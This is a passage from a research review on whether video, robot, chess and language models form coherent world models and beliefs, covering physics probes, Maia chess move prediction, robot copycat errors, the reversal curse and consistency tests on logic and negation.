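| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | Can a linear probe distinguish possible from impossible events? | 58% correct for V-JEPA 2, 49% for VideoMAEv2 |
| Geometry | How much do changes in color and in physics move the internal activity? | Color matters less in deeper layers, but this barely helps to predict the error |
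| Action | Does giving the model the wrong action raise its error? | Yes, in all three models tested |
| Appearance | Does recoloring or freezing a video change the error? | Yes, sometimes upward and sometimes downward |
| Physical validity | Do impossible events have higher error in every setting? | No |
| Calibration | Does one error threshold work for new scenes? | No |

In the most telling check, which tested physical validity, Hristov and colleagues simulated a ball falling toward either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. The impossible events were falling through the platform and stopping in midair over the gap. In both settings, V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped, so its error was higher for the impossible event over the gap but lower for the impossible event on the platform.

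The researchers then chose an error threshold using separate scenes and flagged every video with a higher error as impossible. The table shows the share of videos flagged, calculated from the accuracies they report.

| | Solid platform | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ball stops | possible: 100% flagged | impossible: about 99% flagged |
| Ball falls | impossible: about 54% flagged | possible: about 38% flagged |

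The threshold flagged about 69% of the possible videos, and its overall accuracy was 53.9%. It flagged a fall through the platform more often than a fall through the gap. But the two settings also look different, so the difference in flagging may not reflect any expectation about solid objects.

Tests of appearance support the same conclusion. Shifting the colors of a whole video, which breaks no physical law, lowered V-JEPA 2's error. Replacing a video with a single repeated frame usually raised the error, although a video of objects frozen in mid-fall arguably shows an impossible event. In models that predict video from actions, recoloring raised the error more than a wrong action did, and about 16 times as much in one model. However, a high error may be appropriate for a sudden change of color, since real objects rarely change color.

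These results cast doubt on the 98.1% score for unsupported objects. If the impossible videos in that test mostly show objects that fail to fall, a model whose surprise score rises whenever an object stops would do well without having learned anything about support. The results don't refute the finding that V-JEPA learned object permanence. Hristov and colleagues used one simple kind of scene to test solidity, where V-JEPA had already done badly on GRASP. The original IntPhys tests whether objects persist, keep their shape and move continuously, and it controls for a preference between outcomes.

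### Expectations about the same hidden object

Even a perfect score on these benchmarks wouldn't show that a model's expectations agree with one another, because each pair tests only whether the model has a higher error on one video than on the other. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen. In one impossible video it never comes out, and in another someone lifts the screen and nothing is there. A model could have a high error on both because it has learned one regularity about rolling balls and another about lifted screens, without representing a single hidden ball that accounts for both expectations.

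A test of coherence would compare a model's predictions about the same object. If a ball is behind one of two screens, for example, a model that gives the left screen a probability of 0.7 should give the right one 0.3. V-JEPA outputs a single predicted summary rather than probabilities, so researchers would first have to train a probe to read the ball's expected position from it. They could then lift the left screen to show that nothing is behind it, and check whether the model now expects the ball on the right.

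### Whether one law fits a generator's videos

Experiments with video generators come closer to testing for coherent beliefs, because researchers can measure the motion in a generated video and check whether a single physical law fits it. In *Motion Without State*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine generators a picture of a ball on a track or above angled paddles, and tracked the ball in over 5,000 generated videos.

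A ball that starts from rest can't roll higher than its starting point, since

$$v^2=2g\,(h_0-h),$$

where $v$ is its speed, $g$ the strength of gravity, $h_0$ its starting height and $h$ its current height. Above $h_0$ the right side is negative. Yet generated balls crossed 43 of 49 barriers that were taller than their starting point, even though the prompt said only that the ball moves under gravity.

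The paddles test consistency separately from accuracy. Li and colleagues estimated how bouncy and slippery each generator's ball was from videos with one paddle, then used these values to predict its bounces off three paddles. As a control, they simulated a ball whose bounciness was consistently wrong, 0.5 instead of 0.85. Their method recovered the 0.5 and reduced the error in the predicted angles from 12° to between 1° and 3°, so a generator with false but consistent physics would have passed. Six generators produced enough usable bounces to test. The estimates improved the predictions for only one of them, Seedance 2.0, and its error was still about 24°. Even values fitted directly to the three-paddle videos left errors of 15° to 74°.

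Gravity also changed with the length of the clip. The generators tended to stretch the same event to fill the time available. Since an object that falls a distance $d$ in time $t$ implies $g=2d/t^2$, a fall that takes 8/3 as long implies gravity about seven times weaker. Li and colleagues measured gravity as 5.6 to 7.3 times stronger in three-second clips than in eight-second ones. The wording of the prompt also affected where the ball ended up. When the prompt mentioned that the ball ends up in a tray, it did so in at least 98% of videos from six of seven generators. A neutral prompt lowered the generators' rates by 33 to 96 percentage points, while the rate in a physical simulation was 91% either way.

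Some of this may be faithful copying of the training data. Ordinary video includes slow motion, so a generator that has learned its data well should sometimes produce weak gravity, just as a text predictor should sometimes produce astrology. But slow motion doesn't explain why a ball would climb above its starting point, or why the balls sped up and slowed down with the bumps in a track but hardly accelerated down its overall slope. Playing a real video slowly would weaken the effects of the bumps and the slope equally. The generators seem to have learned how motion looks over a fraction of a second without keeping track of the ball's energy.

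Generators also have trouble with physics other than rolling balls. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight generators on 40 tasks that also cover light, liquids, melting and magnetism. Many of the tasks use ratios that hold whatever the scale or speed of the video. For example, a ball thrown at 45° over level ground should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels. The best generator scored 57.76 out of 100. Fifteen of the 100 points depend on whether objects stay recognizable and the scene is clear enough to measure, and a video that does badly on this gets no credit for its physics, so the score isn't the share of laws the generator obeyed.

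Neither study controlled the generators' training data, so a failure could mean that a model never learned a law or that it learned one only for familiar scenes. To tell which, researchers would have to train a generator on, say, balls that move at certain speeds and test it on faster ones. Li and colleagues do cite an experiment that trained generators from scratch on colliding spheres, in which the generators' predictions got worse with each collision in a chain.

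## Experiments with models trained on human and robot actions

Training pushes an action predictor to match a demonstrator, including the demonstrator's mistakes. A model that does this well may have learned a lot about the task, or mostly the demonstrator's habits. Researchers can use chess to distinguish these possibilities, because there are records of hundreds of millions of human games played online, and computer programs can judge each move far better than the players could.

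### Predicting human chess moves

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine networks called Maia to predict the next move in chess games from the website Lichess. Each network learned from 12 million games between players of similar strength. The weakest group had ratings just above 1100 and the strongest just above 1900, while the site's average was about 1525. The researchers compared Maia with two programs that play to win. Stockfish searches through possible continuations, and Leela learned by playing against itself.

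| Model | Highest accuracy | Rating of the players it predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on 1500-rated players | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |
| Leela, best version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, looking 15 moves deep | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, looking 1 move deep | 39.1% | 1900 |

No model could predict close to 100% of human moves, because the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position. Stockfish and Leela play better chess than any human, so Maia's advantage over them in predicting human moves must come from knowledge of the players. Making Stockfish weaker didn't help it predict weak players. Its strongest version predicted players of almost every level better than its weaker versions did, which suggests that beginners don't simply play like a program that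 looks fewer moves ahead.

Maia's accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a short search through possible continuations. This is probably because search favors moves with good consequences, whether or not a person would notice them. For example, search may find a queen sacrifice that wins by force but looks absurd, though hardly any 1100-rated player would try it. But people do look ahead, and *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) cites later work in which a more restrained search improved predictions. The drop therefore shows only that this particular search was unlike the players' own thinking.

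Giving Maia the previous six moves by each player raised its accuracy by about 3 points. The best move in a position rarely depends on how the players got there, so this gain, too, probably comes from information about the players, such as a plan that one of them has already begun.

Maia was also better than Leela at predicting blunders, but that is a different task from judging whether a player is about to blunder. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained separate networks for the second task, counting a move as a blunder if it cut the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, according to Stockfish. Given only the board, the best one was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached 71.7% when it also received details such as the players' ratings, the time left and Stockfish's score for the position. The researchers report, without giving figures, that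 Maia did far worse at this task.

### One network for players of every level

The nine Maia networks can give an implausible picture of how people improve. For example, they might predict that players rated 1300 and 1500 will find the right move but players rated 1400 will blunder. Tang and colleagues replaced them with a single network, Maia-2, which receives the position and both players' ratings. It predicted 53.3% of moves correctly on average, compared with 51.4% for the best original Maia network.

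The gain in consistency was larger. Tang and colleagues counted how often the predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating, and found that it did in about 27% of positions for Maia-2 and 1% for the original networks. The loss doesn't reward this pattern, but the researchers designed the network to encourage it by having all ratings share most parameters. Sharing parameters can therefore make a model's answers to related questions more consistent even when the objective never compares them.

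However, this consistency concerns people, and the laws of probability don't require it. For example, intermediate players may well fall into a trap that beginners never get far enough to reach.

### Does the model see what the player misses?

A model that predicts a beginner's blunder might represent the threat and predict that the beginner will overlook it, or it might have learned what beginners tend to play in such positions without representing the threat. Its predictions could be identical in both cases, so researchers have to examine its internal representations to tell which is happening.

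Maia-2, which predicts human chess moves, processes the position before it takes the players' ratings into account. Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on its activity before and after the ratings come in. Afterwards, the probes recovered Stockfish's evaluation of the position less accurately than before, and least accurately when the network was predicting weak players' moves. Simpler facts, such as whether the player could capture the opponent's queen, were no harder to recover for weak players than for strong ones.

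This suggests that Maia-2 computes a better assessment of the position than the one it uses to predict a beginner's moves. It would then represent knowledge of chess separately from how much of that knowledge each kind of player has. But the probe results are averages over many positions. A more direct test would select positions where Maia-2 predicts that a player will miss a threat, and probe the model for that threat.

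What Maia-2 learned also can't be attributed entirely to action prediction, because it was trained to predict which moves were legal and who would win, as well as which move the player chose. Training a model to predict the winner directly rewards a good assessment of the position. Earlier researchers read both the board and the players' skill from chess models trained on moves alone, so those models are cleaner evidence in this respect. However, being able to read the board from a model doesn't show whether the model uses it to choose a move.

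### Reading the future from a robot model

Robot models are harder to test because no program can list the true state of a kitchen. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion parameters, has knowledge of how a scene will change. OpenVLA was trained by behavior cloning (copying recorded actions). They call this reinforcement learning in their abstract, since they count behavior cloning as a special case of it.

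OpenVLA converts each camera image into lists of numbers, which the researchers averaged into a single list, $e_t$. They then trained probes to predict how this list would change over the next $K$ steps,

$$\Delta e=e_{t+K}-e_t,$$

from the model's internal activity at step $t$. The table gives the share of the variation that the best probes accounted for in four sets of simulated tasks.

| Steps ahead | $R^2$ of the best probe |
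|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 to 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.16 to 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.33 to 0.55 |
| 30 | 0.52 to 0.67 |

A probe might learn to predict the change from the current image alone, so Molinari and colleagues trained baseline probes on only the numbers that represent the image. Probes with access to the model's internal activity did better in every set of tasks and at every distance. This advantage was less consistent in an early version of OpenVLA, so it seems to have grown with training.

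Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model, but their baseline doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. OpenVLA's internal activity contains information about the arm's next movement that the image lacks. If the arm is about to move left, the image will change in a predictable way, and a probe could learn that connection itself even if OpenVLA hasn't. A stronger baseline would give the probe both the image and the model's chosen action.

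The probes also predict only what usually happens next when the robot behaves normally, which isn't enough for planning. Molinari and colleagues couldn't test for planning by editing the information they had found, because averaging over the image had removed the necessary detail. Their results are good evidence that OpenVLA's activity predicts the near future, but the model's knowledge of what a demonstrator would do might be enough to explain them.

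### When changing the action hardly changes the prediction

Some models take an action as input and predict its result, which ought to require knowledge of the world. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) shows how such a model can instead learn to predict what the demonstrator usually does. In the Push-T task, an expert pushes a T-shaped block to a target. When the expert is far from the block, it nearly always moves toward it. A model trained on these recordings can therefore make good predictions by ignoring the input action and predicting that the agent will approach the block.

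In general, if an expert with policy $\pi$ produced the recordings, the next state $s'$ follows state $s$ with probability

$$P^{\pi}(s'\mid s)=\sum_a P(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

If the expert always takes the same action in some state, the sum has only one term, and a model that ignores the action has the same loss there as one that uses it. The positivity problem from the two-button example can therefore arise even in a model that is supposed to predict the effects of actions.

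Nam and colleagues tested whether this happens by keeping the state fixed, replacing the recorded action with each of nine others, and measuring how much the model's internal prediction changed. They ran the test in four environments with LeWorldModel, which learns by latent prediction. In each environment, the prediction changed less where the expert's behavior was most predictable. This is what one would expect from a model that partly ignores the action, though a small change isn't necessarily a mistake.

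A planner then used models trained only on Push-T to choose actions for new goals. It tried many action sequences and chose the one whose predicted result was closest to the goal. In Avoid-T, the agent has to move around without touching the block, while Stack-T requires contact with it. Every position and movement in these tasks is familiar from Push-T, but many of the combinations are rare.

| Model | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T |
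|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7% | 27.3% | 46.0% |
| DINO-WM, which uses a ready-made image encoder | 74.0% | 11.3% | 40.7% |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7% | 85.3% | 32.0% |
| Predictor that receives true positions | 92.7% | 100.0% | 70.7% |

Biased training data can't fully explain why LeWorldModel did so poorly on Avoid-T. The model may have learned the expert's habits instead of the effects of movement, but the predictor in the last row learned from the same biased behavior and solved Avoid-T every time. Part of the failure must therefore come from how the models represent unfamiliar images.

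Stack-T is better evidence of a gap in knowledge about the world, because even the predictor with true positions did worse there. Nam and colleagues suggest that a movement through open space has much the same effect everywhere, so a model can reuse what it has learned. But the effect of a push depends on exactly where the agent touches the block, and experts demonstrate only some of the possible contacts.

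### Training on actions and outcomes together

The Sensorimotor World Model, which did well on Avoid-T, differs from LeWorldModel mainly in that it is also trained to predict which action led from one state to the next. Its summaries of images therefore have to keep whatever the action changed, so predicting actions may help a model learn about their effects.

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?*, trained two versions of the same network. One learned only to predict video from a given series of robot actions. The other, OneWM, also learned to generate the actions. In testing, both predicted the video from the true actions.

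The researchers also tested the reverse effect, whether learning the outcomes of given actions makes a robot more successful. They compared OneWM with a version that learned to predict both video and actions, but predicted the video without access to the actions.

| Simulated benchmark | Video accuracy, trained on video only | Video accuracy, OneWM | Task success, video predicted without actions | Task success, OneWM |
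|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 22.33 | 22.95 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| LIBERO-Plus (altered scenes) | 20.54 | 21.05 | 53.4% | 59.3% |
| RoboCasa365 | 24.72 | 25.21 | 28.3% | 36.7% |

Video accuracy is measured in decibels, and the gains correspond to roughly 11 to 13% less squared error per pixel. Most other measures of video quality also improved slightly, though one that compares the overall look of real and generated frames got worse on LIBERO. Su and colleagues note that video quality declined slightly in another model, Cosmos 3, when its developers added action prediction, so the benefit may depend on the design.

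Video accuracy is also harder to compare than it seems. OneWM received actions at least partly hidden by noise in 85% of its training examples, while the video-only version always received the true actions. The noise itself might have improved OneWM's accuracy, for instance by making the network less dependent on small details. But OneWM did better despite having far less training on the task the researchers tested.

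These scores measure how well a prediction matches a recorded outcome, so they give little evidence about actions that a demonstrator would never take, where *AnyGoal* found the largest failures. The improvement in task success on LIBERO-Plus is more encouraging, because the robot had to handle changes such as new camera angles and rearranged objects.

A model can also draw on knowledge of the world from other kinds of training. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, succeeded 99.6% of the time on selected LIBERO-Plus tasks with only a carefully written prompt.

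### Carrying on in the same direction

Robot models that receive a record of the past can show a form of causal confusion called the copycat problem, in which they repeat their previous action instead of responding to the scene. Guo and colleagues consider the problem unsolved. *BPP* (2026) adds that a long series of images can mislead a model even without an explicit record of past actions, because it contains many other accidental patterns that the model can learn.

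*MOON* (2026) tested four models that follow written directions through simulated buildings. The researchers looked at moments when a model had just stepped forward and was more than two meters from the correct route. The models carried on without turning in 48% of these cases, whereas a program that knew the shortest path would have done so in only 2%. When the researchers erased the models' record of earlier images, the models' rate fell to 11%.

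Erasing the record also raised the models' chance of reaching their destination from 13.7% to 28.6%. But when a model was still on the route, erasing the record lowered its chance of success from 76.0% to 48.3%. To find out what in the record was hurting performance, the researchers replaced it with other material at least ten steps after a model had left the route. The table includes some success rates calculated from the differences the researchers report.

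| Record that the model received | Success |
|---|---|
| Full record | 13.1% |
| Full record in shuffled order | 13.3% |
| Record from a different scene | 13.8% |
| Only images up to leaving the route | 16.3% |
| Copies of the current image | 17.6% |
| Random noise | 18.6% |
| No record | 26.3% |

Having a long record seems to matter more than what is in it. If the models were just reading their last action from the images and repeating it, noise should have worked about as well as no record. The researchers suggest that the models learned to associate long records with the behavior of experts, who rarely get lost. This resembles self-delusion, since a model that treats its own journey as an expert's has evidence that it is going the right way.

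The models could often find a way back when given more attempts. In 320 cases where a model had failed with its full record, the researchers let it try eight more times, with some randomness in its choices. At least one attempt succeeded in 30.3% of cases with the record and in 61.6% without it. Some of these successes must have been luck, but the difference suggests that habits picked up from demonstrators kept the models from using what they had learned about finding a route.

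Guo and colleagues describe a related problem that more data can't remove. They wanted to add a small module that corrects a robot model's actions, learning from moments when a human operator takes over. If the model proposes action $a_b$ and the operator chooses $a_h$, the module should output the correction $\Delta=a_h-a_b$. Suppose the module receives $a_b$ as an input. Its error is then

$$\Delta-(a_h-a_b)=(a_b+\Delta)-a_h,$$

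which is exactly the error of a new model that tries to imitate the operator from scratch. The module can cancel the original action by copying it with the sign reversed, and it then has to learn the whole task from a handful of corrections. Guo and colleagues avoid this by hiding $a_b$ from the module. With two hours of human data, their method raised a robot's success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%.

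## Questioning language models for logical consistency

Researchers have to use the predictions and internal activity of a chess network or a robot model to infer what it has learned. A language model can also answer questions, so they can test it for coherence by asking questions whose answers constrain one another. They usually ask each question separately so that the model can't match its answer to an earlier one. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is false, so researchers can detect an error without knowing which answer is wrong.

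| Relation | First question | Answer | Second question | Contradictory answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Which network first aired *Seinfeld*? | NBC | On which network did *Seinfeld* premiere? | ABC |
| Negation | Can penguins fly? | No | Is it false that penguins can fly? | No |
| Implication | Is Everest over 8,000 meters high? | Yes | Is Everest over 7,000 meters high? | No |
| Reversal | Who is Tom Cruise's mother? | Mary Lee Pfeiffer | Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son? | She has no son |

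### Early tests on masked models

The first tests used masked models, which answer by filling in a blank. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added words like "not" to thousands of factual sentences. The larger version of BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and was slightly more confident in the second answer. In the largest group of facts, negating a sentence left this model's top answer unchanged 45.0% of the time, compared with 89.4% for one version of ELMo, an older model.

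Kassner and Schütze suspected that the models had read too few negated sentences, so they trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negated ones. The text described 200 subjects using ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad". For 70% of the subjects, it included both kinds of sentence, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". For the rest, it included only one kind, and the model had to work out the other. The model correctly completed 90% of the sentences it had read, but only 20% of the new ones. After further training on sentences labeled true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. The network could therefore learn how negation works, but it hadn't learned this from masked prediction on this small text.

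In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested whether models give the same answer when a question is paraphrased. They used the ParaRel collection, which has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as where someone was born. They measured consistency only on relations with a single right answer, since a model could name two different neighbors of Greece and be right both times. The larger BERT model gave matching answers to 61.1% of pairs of paraphrases. It answered 48.1% of questions correctly in one standard wording, but only 29.5% correctly in every wording. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation was perfectly consistent but only 23.1% accurate, so a model can get a perfect consistency score while knowing almost nothing.

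### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest version named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but produced the right description 0.1% of the time when given the name. For other invented people, whose names came first in the training sentences, the model never produced the right name from the description and gave it no higher probability than a random name.

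Training on other facts in both orders didn't help models trained on "A is B" infer "B is A". But a model like GPT-4 can easily make this inference when "A is B" is in the prompt. So the problem is in using what it learned during training rather than in understanding the relation.

The direction of prediction explains why. For a text in which $A$ comes before $B$, the next-token loss is

$$-\ln P(A)-\ln P(B\mid A).$$

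Training on "A is B" makes $B$ more likely after $A$. The reverse question depends on how likely $A$ is after $B$, which doesn't appear in the loss. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified next-token model trained only on forward facts learns nothing that favors the right answer to the reverse question. Such a model can still assign coherent probabilities to strings, because "A is B" and "B is A" are different strings.

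### Does masked training remove it?

Masked training can hide $A$ and have the model predict it from $B$, but how much text it hides matters. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained models on made-up pairs of short token sequences, then gave them one half of a pair and asked for the other.

| Training objective | Correct, forward | Correct, backward |
|---|---|---|
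| Next-token prediction | 100% | 0% |
| Next-token prediction, with every text also reversed token by token | 100% | 0% |
| Masked prediction, fixed share hidden | 21% | 22% |
| Masked prediction, any share hidden | 100% | 100% |

Hiding a fixed share of the tokens often leaves part of a long name visible, so the model rarely has to produce the whole name. Reversing the order of all the tokens fails because it scrambles the names. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) had more success with reversed text that kept names intact.

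Masked diffusion models such as LLaDA, which are trained with any share of the text hidden, suffer less from the reversal curse, the difficulty of recalling in one direction what was learned in the other. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, asked models for the next or previous line of a poem. LLaDA got 48.8% of next lines and 42.4% of previous lines right, compared with 82.7% and 34.3% for GPT-4o. Much of LLaDA's greater consistency thus comes from doing worse on next lines.

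A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions may still store each direction separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on invented facts, some of them in only one order. On facts about fictional celebrities, a masked model answered 86.4% of the reverse questions correctly, while an ordinary next-token model scored close to zero. But the masked model's score also fell to zero when the researchers never hid the name that the reverse question asks for during training. The model's internal activity for a fact was far from its activity for the reversed fact, and the researchers used linear probes but found no consistent step from one to the other. They conclude that the model probably stores the two directions as separate entries.

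Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out a further puzzle. Hiding the first word of "A is B" trains a model to fill the blank before "is B", but the reverse question has the blank after "B is". In a one-layer model, a visible $B$ contributes

$$\alpha\,Y_{A,B}$$

to the score for $A$. The number $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly $B$ suggests $A$, wherever the two words stand, and only the attention weight $\alpha$ depends on their positions. Training on one word order therefore also helps with the other. But predicting $B$ from $A$ uses a different number, $Y_{B,A}$, which fits the finding of separate entries. The same sentence teaches the model both numbers, so they usually agree, but it is hard to see what would keep them in agreement if later training changed one of them.

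### How current models handle reversed questions

In 2023, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though Berglund and colleagues let it try ten times. The gap is now much smaller. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions about facts it could reproduce in their original context. Reasoning narrowed the gap from 9 percentage points to 2.

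Some of the improvement may come from training text that states facts in both orders. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found in a controlled study that training on such text made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical.

When Calderon and colleagues offered a choice of answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. They conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions and merely fail to recall it. A simpler possibility is that, once the prompt lists four bands, a model recalls where each first played, which is the direction it learned, and picks the one that matches. Success at multiple choice shows that the model has stored the fact, but not that it has stored it in both directions.

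### Consistent mistakes and free choices

A model that gives correct answers will usually give consistent ones, whether or not its beliefs are connected, so its mistakes are more informative. If a model has a single map of the world that places a city too far north, its answers should place the city too far north however the question is worded, and should also get the city's distance from other cities wrong.

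Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, tested whether GPT-4o's answers were consistent with each other. GPT-4o made the same mistakes regardless of the exact wording or language of the prompt, but it often gave inconsistent answers to substantially different questions that depended on the same information. They suggest that GPT-4o may not have a single world model behind its answers. This inconsistency is stronger evidence against coherent beliefs than inconsistency across paraphrases would be, because the stable mistakes show that the answers weren't just guesses. Some of the inconsistency could still come from the extra steps that different questions require, since a model might locate two cities correctly but miscalculate the distance between them.

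In a talk, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI described using questions to map how a model's claims support one another. He similarly concluded that the resulting pictures of the world were only partly coherent and often contained blatant contradictions.

Questions with several right answers can also help separate consistency from knowledge. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023) asked OpenAI's models to continue ambiguous number sequences. For example, 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8 if each number doubles, or with 7 if the steps grow by one. More capable models chose the same continuation across contexts much more often.

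*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters et al., ACL 2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stay the same as a conversation continues, using multiple-choice questions on which any option counts as correct. Size alone did not make models more consistent, but further pretraining on code and mathematics did. Such pretraining normally keeps the same prediction objective, so the improvement probably came from the text. Training on code and proofs may reward a model for keeping track of what was established earlier, since a variable defined on one line has to mean the same thing on the next.

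However, the models trained on code and mathematics also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues take this to mean that superficially consistent answers don't necessarily go together with consistent beliefs. The two results on scale may not conflict, because OpenAI's more capable models differed from the weaker ones in more than size.

### Newer models, with and without reasoning

The models of 2026 have all been post-trained, so their answers are limited evidence about the effects of prediction training alone, but they show how much inconsistency remains. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 simple logic questions and four variations of each. One question gives the rule that if it is raining then the ground is wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. One variation replaces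 the rule with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining".

| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 98.6% | 96.9% |

If GPT-5.4-mini had been 98.9% accurate on every version, with independent errors, it would have got all five right about 95% of the time. The variations were clearly harder for it, but rewording alone doesn't explain this, since it got 98.7% of passive-voice versions right, compared with 84.6% of double negations and 72.4% of contrapositives.

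Reasoning made GPT-5.4 more consistent on three of the seven kinds of question and made no difference on three others. But on questions about "all" and "some", its score for getting all five versions right fell from 92% to 20%. It answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of these 250 questions, and Gu and Chen counted every such answer as wrong. Without this category, reasoning raised its overall score from 85.7% to 97.7%. Gu and Chen describe the failure as too much caution. But the caution is defensible if any of the questions require inferring "some" from "all", because in modern logic, if there are no unicorns, "all unicorns are white" is true and "some unicorns are white" is false.

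Language models still often mishandle negation in open-ended questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that models had answered correctly and inserted words such as "not" or "never", as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any other city would be a correct answer, but the models often repeated "Madrid". Averaged over the benchmarks, the rate of repeating the original answer was 39.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 52.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 71.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

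A person might take such an odd question for a typing error, and the models may have processed it as one too. But in the internal activity of four open models, "not" weakens the original answer and strengthens a favored alternative of the same kind, such as Paris. When the original answer is too strong for this to overcome, the models tend to repeat it, so they fail more often on facts they are confident about. This looks like a weakness in processing negation, at least in those four models, and doesn't show that they believe Madrid isn't the capital of Spain.

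The best models do better when the logic is explicit. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested whether models could follow a specified meaning of "not", and checked their written reasoning against a logic program. Among correct answers with checkable reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol never contradicted the program (0 of 219 and 0 of 262 cases), while Llama 3 did so in 39.4% of cases. Models can still apply their standards inconsistently. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly objected to a badly formed assumption in one proof but overlooked the same flaw in another.

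### What a contradiction shows

A model can give contradictory answers without having contradictory beliefs, because it may have understood a question differently from the researcher. When *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) asked GPT-3.5 for the probability of an event and of its opposite, many of the worst contradictions arose because the model had overlooked "not" or given the probability of the wrong event. GPT-4 didn't have this problem. Some of Gu and Chen's double negations are ambiguous even for people. The expected answer to "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" is "yes", but someone who knows that the ground is wet might naturally reply "No, it's wet".

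Researchers can reduce such misunderstandings by specifying what "not" means, or detect them by reading the model's reasoning. A harmless rewording, such as changing a sentence to the passive voice, is also a useful control. If a model handles it well but fails on contrapositives, the problem is unlikely to be a general sensitivity to wording.

A model may also hold a belief but fail to retrieve it, and then guess. Calderon and colleagues test for this by putting the fact back in its original context, by offering a choice of answers, or by letting the model reason first. When models built for reasoning were allowed to reason, they recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't otherwise recall reliably, and at most 20% of the facts they didn't seem to have stored. If a contradiction disappears under these conditions, poor retrieval probably caused it. A model that answers "I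 don't know" to a reverse question hasn't contradicted itself.

Guesses usually change when someone repeats the question, so asking it several times gives a baseline for how much disagreement to expect. Guessing probably explains part of the early results. The larger BERT gave matching answers to 65.2% of paraphrase pairs when at least one wording produced the right answer, but to only 48.1% when none did. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) altered irrelevant parts of the context and found that, across 26 models, answers that changed less were more likely to be correct.

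The best evidence of inconsistent beliefs would be two answers that conflict even though the model clearly understood both questions and gave the same answers when they were repeated or reworded. Wolfram and Schein's results come closest to this. Even then, a model might be answering one question as a specialist would and the other as the general public would, as one might expect from training on text by many authors. Researchers could test this by asking both questions in the style of the same encyclopedia. If the conflict disappeared, it would have come from the model imitating different kinds of writers.

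## Questioning language models for coherent probabilities

A model that accepts three claims that can't all be true may simply be unsure of each one, as in the museum example. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by asking for probabilities and checking whether they satisfy the laws of probability.

### Human-like errors in 2024

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. They asked about each event and about combinations of the two, then put the answers into formulas that should equal zero, such as

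$$P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B).$$

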